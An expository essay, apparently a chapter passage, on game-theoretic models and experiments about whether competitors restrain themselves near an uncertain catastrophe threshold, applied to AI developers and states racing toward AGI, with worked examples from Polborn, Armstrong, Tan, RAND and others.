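Barrett and Dannenberg's students made only one decision. Countries and companies can watch one another over time, and they may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment that included both features, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. It used Milinski's ten-round game with $40 per person and added proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money.

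Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120, and their average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90%. Another ten knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and their chance was 42%. The remaining groups started with the same range but received an unexpected warning halfway through. Groups told that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did no better, at 38%. Groups told that it was between $108 and $132 reached 61%, but with only ten groups in each treatment, this improvement was not statistically significant.

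The 42% is consistent with strong cooperation in those groups. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so guaranteeing safety would have cost the players all their money. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly cooperative group would have paid about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of missing the threshold. The groups paid $101 on average, close to that ideal and far above the $11 predicted by pure self-interest. Dannenberg and colleagues got almost the same result with this range in 2015.

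The wide warning is a better test of cooperation, because the group's best plan after hearing it was to pay $156 and be safe. These groups paid only $109. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten reached the fully safe total of $132, or $22 per player. Most seemed content to aim for the average threshold of $120, although that left them with a 50% chance of catastrophe.

### When the threat of an unknown threshold is enough

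Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, reaches a more hopeful result. In his model, several users share a resource that renews itself fully but collapses for good if their total use ever exceeds a fixed limit. They know that their present level is safe but not where the limit is. If they try a higher level, they learn only whether they have crossed it.

If these users increase their use at all, they do so once and then stop. Diekert showed in an earlier version of the work that the more valuable the safe level is, the less they experiment. If it is valuable enough, selfish users can keep to it and not experiment at all, because each fears losing what they already have.

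In a simplified example, two users take equal shares of a safe total of 140 units a year, and the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 200. A user who takes one more unit raises its income by 1/70 but runs a 1/60 risk of losing everything, so it holds back. If the safe total is only 110, one more unit adds 1/55 for a 1/90 risk, so the user takes it. A sole owner would still hold back at 110, because the extra unit would add only 1/110. Sharing therefore weakens restraint, and the more users there are, the higher the safe total must be for them to hold back. With ten equal users and a limit that could still be as high as 200, it would have to be about 182.

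In both Barrett's and Diekert's models, selfish parties respect an uncertain threshold only when the expected loss from one more small step exceeds the gain. Barrett's countries are heading for catastrophe and must keep making costly efforts to avoid it, whereas Diekert's users already have a level of use they know is safe and need only refrain from taking more.

Developers of a dangerous technology resemble Diekert's users in this respect, as long as any disaster would follow promptly, so that the present frontier has proved safe. Whether a developer goes further depends heavily on how much it has to lose. If one user in the example receives only 10 of the safe 140, an extra unit raises its income by a tenth for the same one-in-60 risk, so the risk is worth taking. Similarly, a struggling company may be less afraid than a profitable one of losing what it has now.

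### What small games can show about large stakes

Participants in these experiments could lose at most a few tens of euros or dollars. The small stakes are a less serious problem than the ratio of loss to gain, because multiplying all the gains and losses by a million would leave the critical width unchanged. If the developer in the first example stood to lose 10,000 instead of 100, the critical width would be 5,000, and with a range of 50 to 150 the developer would stop at 50. A government that believed crossing meant extinction might therefore show restraint that students with €15 at stake had no reason to show. But a company's owners might count only the value of the company as their loss, no matter how many people would die.

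Players in the laboratory also agreed about the danger, because the experimenters had told them the range. Real competitors may disagree about whether a threshold exists at all. With the narrow range of 90 to 110, the front-runner stopped at 90. A developer that believes in the same range but is 70% sure there is no threshold would plan to go to almost 107, accepting what it sees as a 25% chance of crossing. If the threshold does exist, as its more worried rivals believe, the chance is over 80%.

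One such developer is enough to endanger everyone, because the danger depends only on how far the most advanced developer has gone. In the payment games, contributions add up, so players can make up for someone who gives too little. In the certain treatment of the chip experiment, students often bought more than they had promised when the pledges fell short. Cautious developers cannot compensate for a reckless one. However, developers do not need everyone's effort to stay safe at the present frontier. None of these experiments tested how people behave when the most advanced player alone decides the outcome.

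Real negotiators have more time and better tools than students exchanging one or two rounds of anonymous messages. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it did not sway genuine free riders. States can also inspect one another and penalize violations. But Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger, and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game.

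Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments who faced a wide range of possible thresholds pledged slightly more on average than those who knew the threshold, but then bought about half as many chips. Ambitious pledges to avoid a danger are therefore weak evidence that the parties will avoid it when the threshold is uncertain.

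## How close rivals go when they choose at once

Polborn's theoretical analysis covers a case that none of the threshold experiments tested, in which everyone's fate depends only on how far the most advanced developer goes. In his model, developers choose how far to go at the same time, so they cannot respond to each other. Rivals who can watch each other may behave differently.

### The rules of the contest

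Each of *N* developers chooses a level *x* between zero and some maximum. A higher level means less restraint, which for an AI developer means letting the system do more on its own. Up to a certain level, the technology is known to be safe. Beyond that level, the probability *F*(*x*) of having crossed the catastrophe threshold rises steadily, but it stays below 1 even at the maximum because the technology may turn out to be harmless. Only the highest level anyone chooses affects this probability.

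If no catastrophe follows, the developers compete for a prize, and developer *i* wins with probability

*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + *x*₂^α + … + *x*_N^α).

The exponent α measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in capability raises the chance of winning. A rival that is 10% more capable than the other wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30. The same formula can describe each rival's share of a market instead of its chance of taking all of it.

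A developer that survives without winning receives 0, a catastrophe costs every developer 1, and the winner receives a prize π, which may differ from one developer to the next. Each developer's expected payoff is therefore

(chance of survival) × (chance of winning) × π − (chance of catastrophe).

A developer with a prize of 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk in return for a chance of winning ten points higher. Compton's first reaction to the fear of igniting the atmosphere corresponds to a prize of 0. Polborn thinks almost everyone's prize is below 1, since a developer with a prize of 1 would be willing to toss a coin between victory and catastrophe even when it could lose the race and be certain to survive.

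### Why the most reckless developer sets the level

A developer below the frontier can catch up and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk of catastrophe. In any equilibrium where the developers do not randomize, they therefore all choose the same level, including those who fear catastrophe far more than they want the prize.

That shared level is stable only if no developer wants to go beyond it. The developer with the largest prize has the strongest reason to do so. If staying put is best for that developer, it is best for all the others too, so only that developer's preferences affect which levels are stable.

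As on the ladder, it is always an equilibrium for every developer to go to the maximum, because one that held back alone would only reduce its own chance of winning. Polborn suggests that criminal gangs fighting over a city face a similar problem, since each gains by being more violent than the others, but the government will crack down on all of them if violence passes some unknown level.

### What can hold rivals back

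Whether the developers can stop short of the maximum depends on the survival elasticity, Polborn's term for the percentage by which the survival probability falls when the level rises by 1%. If the survival probability is 60% at level 100 and 58.8% at level 101, it has fallen by 2% of its value, so the elasticity is 2.

For a level to be stable, the survival elasticity there must be at least

[(*N* − 1) / *N*²] × απ / (1 + π/*N*),

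where π is the largest prize. The numerator measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning and what that improvement is worth. The denominator is what a developer loses in a catastrophe, namely 1 plus its expected share of the prize. A small step beyond the others must therefore reduce everyone's chance of survival by enough to outweigh what the developer gains in the contest.

Greater decisiveness raises the elasticity that restraint requires. With any positive prize, the maximum level is the only equilibrium once decisiveness is high enough, so fear of the catastrophe doesn't guarantee restraint. This result depends on Polborn's assumption that loosening restraints costs nothing. If each further step were expensive enough, developers would stop for that reason, and those with little interest in winning might stay behind the frontier.

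### A prize worth a tenth of the loss

Polborn works through a case in which the risk of catastrophe rises in direct proportion to the level. He gives the most eager developer a prize of 0.1, a tenth of the loss from catastrophe. His formula for the risk at the lowest level where developers might stop is

risk = 1 / [1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*) / (απ)].

With two rivals and a decisiveness of 3, the risk is 1/15, or about 6.7%. If one rival goes 1% further, its chance of winning rises by about 0.75 percentage points, which adds 0.0007 to its expected payoff after allowing for the prize and the chance of surviving to collect it. The risk of catastrophe also rises, by about 0.067 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by the same amount, so both rivals could stop at 1/15.

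If decisiveness is 30, the risk rises to 41.7%. Each developer then has an expected payoff of −0.39, compared with 0.05 if all had stayed at the safe level. Even at the 6.7% risk, both developers have slightly negative payoffs.

The formula does not contain the rate at which risk rises with the level. If a technical advance halved the risk at every level, the developers would go twice as far and face the same danger as before, unless they reached the maximum first.

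One eager developer can also undo another's caution. If two rivals each valued the prize at a thousandth of the loss, then under the formula they could stop at a risk of about 0.7% with a decisiveness of 30. If one of them instead valued it at a tenth of the loss, the lowest possible risk would again be 41.7%, and the cautious developer would go just as far as the eager one.

The formula accounts only for very small steps beyond the other rivals, so it can give a level of risk at which a larger step would still benefit a developer. With five rivals and a decisiveness of 30, it gives a risk of 32%. If one developer then goes 5% further than the other four, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 52%, and the risk of catastrophe rises to 33.6%. Its expected payoff improves from −0.306 to −0.302, so the five would not stay at 32%, and that figure doesn't show that more competition is safer.

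Polborn's full equilibrium condition rules out such leaps as well as small steps. The table compares the figures from his formula with the lowest risk that meets the full condition in the same example.

| Rivals | Decisiveness 3, formula | Decisiveness 3, full condition | Decisiveness 30, formula | Decisiveness 30, full condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
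| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Having more rivals still reduces the risk in these cases, as Polborn claims, but when decisiveness is high, the reduction is much smaller than his formula predicts. Going from two rivals to ten lowers the risk by about a sixth, compared with half under his formula.

### Which equilibrium to expect

These percentages are the lowest risks that rivals could sustain, and the actual risk may be much higher. In the linear example, every higher level is also an equilibrium, because a further step becomes more dangerous as the level rises. Two rivals with a decisiveness of 3 could settle at 6.7%, at 30% or at the maximum, depending on what each expects of the other.

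Polborn draws on Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, to justify concentrating on the safest equilibrium. That paper studies shared goods whose total is not simply the sum of individual contributions. Under the "weakest-link" rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. The usual illustration is a low-lying island where each household builds part of the sea wall, and the lowest part determines whether the island floods. Restraint works this way in Polborn's model because the least restrained developer determines the risk for all.

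Islanders have a good reason to match each other, because a household that builds its part lower floods itself and one that builds higher wastes its effort. Hirshleifer found that people should provide much more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary shared good, and he regarded the best equilibrium as the natural one to coordinate on. Polborn adds a prize for whoever builds lowest, which makes this optimism much harder to justify.

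Even without such a prize, people do not always reach the best outcome. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report that their laboratory results strongly supported the theory when subjects moved one after another, but that subjects choosing simultaneously made only partial progress toward the ideal. Polborn likewise notes that the developers in his model could avoid settling on a needlessly dangerous level if they moved in sequence.

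Private information creates another difficulty. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own cost of contributing. They find several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient. AI developers have a similar problem if they do not know how much their rivals want to win, because the safest stable level depends on the most eager developer.

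### Would a lone developer be safe?

In Polborn's model, a developer with no rivals takes no risk, even when the prize is a thousand times as large as the loss. It wins the prize at any level of capability, and Polborn assumes that capability is valuable only for beating someone else, so the developer has no reason to go beyond the safe level.

A more capable AI can usually do more for its owner's customers whether or not a rival exists. The lone developer in the earlier example earned *x* for stopping safely at level *x*, stood to lose a further 0.5 in a disaster, and accepted a 25% risk. Suppose it now has one rival with the same payoffs, and each earns its own level multiplied by its share of the market, with Polborn's formula determining the shares. The lowest risk at which the two can stop is then

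α / (α + 4).

With a decisiveness of 3, the risk is 43%, and more than half of that risk would exist without competition. The risk falls to 20% when decisiveness is 1, which is less than the lone developer accepts. This is because each rival expects just half the market but would suffer its own full loss in a disaster, and a small lead gains it too little to make up for that. In this example, rivalry raises the risk only when decisiveness exceeds about 1.3.

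The two would still be better off if neither had started. At a decisiveness of 1, each has an expected payoff of −0.02, whereas the lone developer gains 0.06. Competition can therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe and still leave each competitor with an expected loss.

A developer may also take risks to reach a reward sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from another group's worked example and does not estimate. If all three followed the same rule, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the chance would be 6%.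 Some risk would remain, partly because the labs would still prefer to earn their rewards earlier, and partly because a capable AI in the model carries some state risk in every month it exists, even during a pause.

A lone firm, too, may not count all the harm it might do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares the best choice for a monopolist with the best choice for society when a firm can release a possibly unsafe AI. The two agree only if the harm to others divided by the firm's liability equals the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. For example, if consumers gain twice as much as the firm, the harm to others must be twice the firm's liability. A catastrophe that killed millions would do vastly more harm to others than any company could pay for, so a monopolist would be too willing to take the risk.

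### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A large μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. The other important quantity is enmity, *e*. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

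The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster, which arises only if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

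*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams and then for five, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
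|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% → 20% | 8% → 33% | 23% → 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0% → 0% | 2.1% → 0.5% | 8% → 19% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

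Throughout the model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leading team gives up just enough safety to keep the second team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 1 gives a 70% chance of disaster, so close races are especially dangerous. But knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams have a 42% chance of disaster if they know both capabilities and a 56% chance if each knows only its own.

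Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. The teams themselves would benefit, as a formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, makes clear. A team's average payoff is the chance of a safe outcome multiplied by

1/*n* + [(*n* − 1)/*n*] × (1 − *e*).

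When five teams know everyone's capabilities and μ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises this payoff from about 0.03 to 0.20. Most of the increase comes from the teams caring less about losing, since the chance of disaster falls only from 83% to 67%.

### A limited budget for speed and safety

Polborn later reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors by changing the trade-off they face. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

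The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm "whether they're in the market or not", so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

A firm might value a safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at −1 and a rival's safe victory at 0. If AGI has a 55% chance of being catastrophic no matter who builds it, the expected value is −0.10 if the firm wins and −0.55 if a rival does. The firm would rather win than lose, but would most prefer that nobody build AGI. It could sincerely call for regulation of the whole industry while spending heavily to stay ahead. Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that AI companies' calls for rules need not be purely public-spirited.

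Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. Limits on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

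### Why the models disagree about numbers

In Polborn's first model, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer that steps beyond the frontier endangers itself whether or not it wins the contest. Adding rivals hardly changes this danger but reduces the benefit of a small lead. At a decisiveness of 3, being 1% stronger than everyone else adds about 0.75 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning against one rival and 0.48 points against four. Developers can therefore stop earlier when they have more rivals.

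In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that lowers its safety adds danger only if it wins. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five cuts each team's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. Lowering safety still raises that chance by at least as much as it did with two teams, because more teams are close together near the top and a small gain in speed can overtake them. Adding teams therefore gives each one more reason to lower its safety.

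In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms share a budget, so each new firm leaves less for the others. Polborn's first model has no such budget, since restraint uses no resources and a new developer takes nothing from the others. Either result can hold, depending on whether newcomers bring their own researchers and chips or draw them away from existing firms.

Gan's model also gives different results under different assumptions about the danger. In his main version, the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab contributes a smaller share as the number of labs grows. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research, three use 50%, and four or five use 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

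In an alternative version, each lab working at a given speed adds the same amount of hazard. Each lab then takes account of only a third of the danger its own research creates, but that fraction no longer shrinks as others join. Under Gan's formula, five labs would each work at the same speed as two, because the effect of having more rivals is offset by the effect of expecting a smaller share of the industry's value. Together, though, the five would create two and a half times as much hazard as the two. So each lab can become more cautious while the total danger grows. This cannot happen in Polborn's model, where a second developer at the same level adds no risk.

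Polborn's assumption fits a danger that appears at the same level of capability in every system. If each lab's system could instead fail in its own way, five systems at the same level would be more likely to cause a disaster than two. Developers using similar methods probably face both kinds of danger.

A rival can also make a firm more cautious, because the firm may prefer to wait and learn from the rival's release. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms choose between releasing an AI immediately and testing it for another period. The first to release gains a larger market share, but its experience helps show whether the other firm's system is safe. If the advantage of being first is strong, both may release too early. If private testing is unreliable and the two systems are very similar, each may prefer to let the other take the risk, and fewer firms may release early than would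 be best for the two together. This can happen because a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm, whereas nobody could learn from a rival's mistake if it caused extinction.

Polborn's conclusion about numbers also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the most reckless developer already present. More rivals reduce the risk for any given level of eagerness, but they also make it more likely that at least one developer is very eager. Suppose each developer independently has a one-in-five chance of valuing the prize as much as avoiding catastrophe, and otherwise values it a tenth as much. The chance that at least one developer is the more eager type is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. If the developers know each other's preferences, decisiveness is 3, and they reach the safest equilibrium in the linear example, the average risk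 rises from 16% with two developers to 21% with five.

A merger would lower the risk only if it changed who was most eager. If three equally eager developers became two, the lowest stable risk would rise slightly in Polborn's model, from 40.5% to 41.7% at a decisiveness of 30. If one developer was more eager than the others and the merger put it under more cautious management, the risk could fall sharply.

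## Whether shared ruin deters a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster that would strike every competitor alike need not by itself deter a race, however terrible it would be. Each competitor faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets its rival do so, so the size of the loss does not affect which it prefers. Many people expect a terrible enough disaster to be a deterrent because they assume no competitor would risk ruin for a lead.

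### Why the loss cancels

In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy AGI. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both countries lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

following: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

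Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each country 100 and the prize is 20. The expected payoff is −14 for deploying first and −20 for following. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −194 and −200. In both cases, going first is better by 6, even though the country expects a loss from it.

With these numbers, a country prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds 12.5, but it can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss. Tan states an extra condition for the region to exist, but his thresholds imply that when the winner takes everything, any risk of a costly catastrophe creates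 the region.

In Polborn's first model, a shared loss restrains developers because a developer that moves past the frontier creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that goes first creates no new danger, because a system with the same chance of failure will be deployed anyway.

### How early the rivals deploy

Tan assumes that safety research raises π quickly at first and then more slowly. The formula is π = 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate of learning. The table applies his thresholds to a prize that stays at 20, a deployment cost of 10 and a λ of 0.2 a year. The percentages are the chance of catastrophe at deployment.

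| Each country's loss from a catastrophe | Racing countries deploy | Deployer breaks even | Both countries together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | after 3.5 years (50%) | after 12.4 years (8.3%) | after 15.5 years (4.5%) |
| 1,000 | after 3.5 years (50%) | after 23.1 years (1.0%) | after 26.5 years (0.5%) |

The joint break-even point in the last column comes later because a catastrophe does 2*D* of damage to the two countries together, and the deployer counts only its own half. Tan treats this point as the social optimum, but it is only the minimum wait, because his formulas include no penalty for waiting and further research would make deployment safer still.

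The race is worse if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose one country believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, deploying first seems to reduce the country's expected loss by 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the country would go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry.

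Tan concludes that a warning shot, meaning a serious accident that falls short of ruin, would not slow the race. If it leads both countries to expect a worse catastrophe than they had before, *D* rises but still cancels, while any saviour premium grows. He makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring in new rules that change the payoffs.

The countries could also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they believed, and π does not cancel. If they concluded that safety research works half as fast as they had thought (λ = 0.1), the racing countries in the table would wait 6.9 years instead of 3.5. Tan's argument therefore applies to accidents that change opinions about how bad a catastrophe would be, but less to those that change opinions about how likely it is.

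### Making the deployer pay

Unlike shared ruin, a penalty that falls only on the deployer gives each developer a reason not to be the one who deploys. Tan proposes that developers put money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying a system, and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The forfeit cannot depend on the catastrophe itself, because there might be nobody left to collect the money.

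In the original example, with π at 80% and *D* at 100, a liability of 100 raises the prize at which countries start to deploy from 12.5 to 37.5, the deployer's original break-even point. Tan's "double liability rule" sets liability at 2*D*, or 200, which raises that prize to 62.5, where the two countries together break even. He accepts that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and recommends liability mainly for survivable disasters. Smaller sums would still help, since a liability of 50 raises that prize to 25.

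In Tan's formula, a deployer owes the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under his proposal an uncertified deployer forfeits the money either way. Because the forfeit is certain, it can be much smaller. In the example, a forfeit of 40 would have the same effect as a liability of 200 with a one-in-five chance of falling due. If *D* meant extinction, even the smaller amount would be too large to pay. Tan's competitors are also sovereign countries, and no regulator has the power to collect from both. The scheme would suit companies under one government better.

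Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower got 40%, the trigger would again be 62.5, and with equal shares neither country would have any reason to go first. When the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the follower's share has to be about 49%.

### If the rival might hold back

Tan's comparison leaves out the case where nobody deploys, which in the example is worth 0 to each country, better than either −14 or −20. He omits it because he is describing a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". His result depends on this assumption. He notes that in a nuclear standoff, not striking preserves the peace, so the destruction a war would cause does deter a first strike. Waiting would have the same value in an AI race if the rival could be expected to wait too.

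Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for that. In their model for the research organization RAND, two countries each choose steady or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other *B*. If the countries choose differently, the steady one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Accelerating alone pays off when

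(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which adds 2.4 to its expected payoff before subtracting the shared cost *c*. If *c* is 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and receive 4 each when they would have received 6 each by developing steadily. If *c* is 3, accelerating alone yields only 5.4, so steady development by both is an equilibrium. Acceleration by both is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates receives 3.6 − *c* by holding back and 6 − *c* by accelerating. The shared cost cancels in that comparison, which is the one Tan makes, but it doesn't cancel when the rival develops steadily.

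Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds and returns before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and both countries commit to a course in advance. Even with *c* at 3, restraint fails if accelerating alone earns more than about 0.07 extra per round, because these gains accumulate over an average of nine rounds before AGI arrives. Ordinary profits from better AI products can therefore lead countries to race even when fear of catastrophe would otherwise restrain them.

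In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that a one-shot game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, but that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

### One table, several games

A single payoff table can represent all of these situations. Two developers each choose to build or pause. A system causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, in which case each developer loses *D*. If the winner's system is safe, the winner gains *W* and the other developer loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system affects the payoffs. The entries are one developer's expected payoffs.

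| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **Developer builds** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

In the right-hand column, *D* cancels, so building is always better by (1 − *p*)*W*. In the left-hand column, *D* remains, so building is better only if *p* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Let *W* be 25 and *D* 100, so that the dividing line is 20%. If *p* is 10%, building yields 12.5 against a rival that pauses. Against a rival that builds, building yields −10 and pausing yields −32.5. Both developers therefore build and end up with −10, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 30%, building against a rival that pauses yields −12.5, so each prefers to pause as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if either doubts the other.

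A developer prefers a mutual pause to a race if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above a dividing line, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the line is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the line is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1%, so a developer can prefer a mutual pause even if it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

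In the stag hunt, a developer does better to pause if the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*). With *p* at 30%, that threshold is 58%, and it would fall to 6% if the catastrophe were ten times as bad. The size of the disaster therefore has no effect on a developer certain that its rival will build, but it has a large effect on one that sees even a modest chance that its rival will pause. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better to build however likely its rival is to pause.

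Chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other, cannot arise from this table, because building is always the best reply to building. It is also impossible in the RAND model when *c* is positive, although the RAND appendix suggests otherwise. Chicken becomes possible if each system can fail independently, because a second builder then adds to the danger. The next table shows the resulting games when *D* is 100. "Building dominates" means that a developer prefers to build regardless of what its rival does.

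| Value of winning | One shared danger | Separate dangers, losing costs *W* | Separate dangers, losing costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Prisoner's dilemma below 50%, stag hunt above | Prisoner's dilemma below 50%, stag hunt above | Building dominates below 33%, chicken to 50%, pausing dominates above |
| 25 | Prisoner's dilemma below 20%, stag hunt above | Prisoner's dilemma below 20%, stag hunt to 25%, pausing dominates above | Building dominates below 11%, chicken to 20%, pausing dominates above |
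| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma below 9.1%, stag hunt above | Prisoner's dilemma below 9.1%, stag hunt to 10%, pausing dominates above | Building dominates below 4.8%, chicken to 9.1%, pausing dominates above |

If pausing is the dominant strategy, a developer should pause even if it knows its rival will build. Tan's conclusion thus also depends on the game ending with the first deployment, before a second system can add to the risk.

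### A moratorium that somebody still wins

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the system of a state that pauses is perfectly safe. The winner depends on the capability gap between the states, their choices and luck. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the loss from a catastrophe on the same scale.

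The model produces four "worlds". In *Preemption* both states race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. In *Trust* either of these outcomes is stable. In *Subversion* the leading state pauses while the one behind races. The next table gives the boundaries between these worlds that follow from the model's formulas when a safe loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part.

| World | States equally capable | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
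|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

At a gap of 0.2, the weaker state has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it alone races, so it is tempted to subvert the leader's caution. States have more reason for restraint when the winner gains less over a safe loser. If a safe loser still receives 30% of the winner's payoff, Trust between equals begins at a *C* of 0.8 and Safe Harmony at 5.9.

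Here the cost of catastrophe, *C*, affects a state's choice even when its rival races, because the risk depends on who wins. A state that pauses against an equal rival still wins 18% of the time, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12.3%. If *C* is above 8.9, that reduction outweighs the lost chance of victory.

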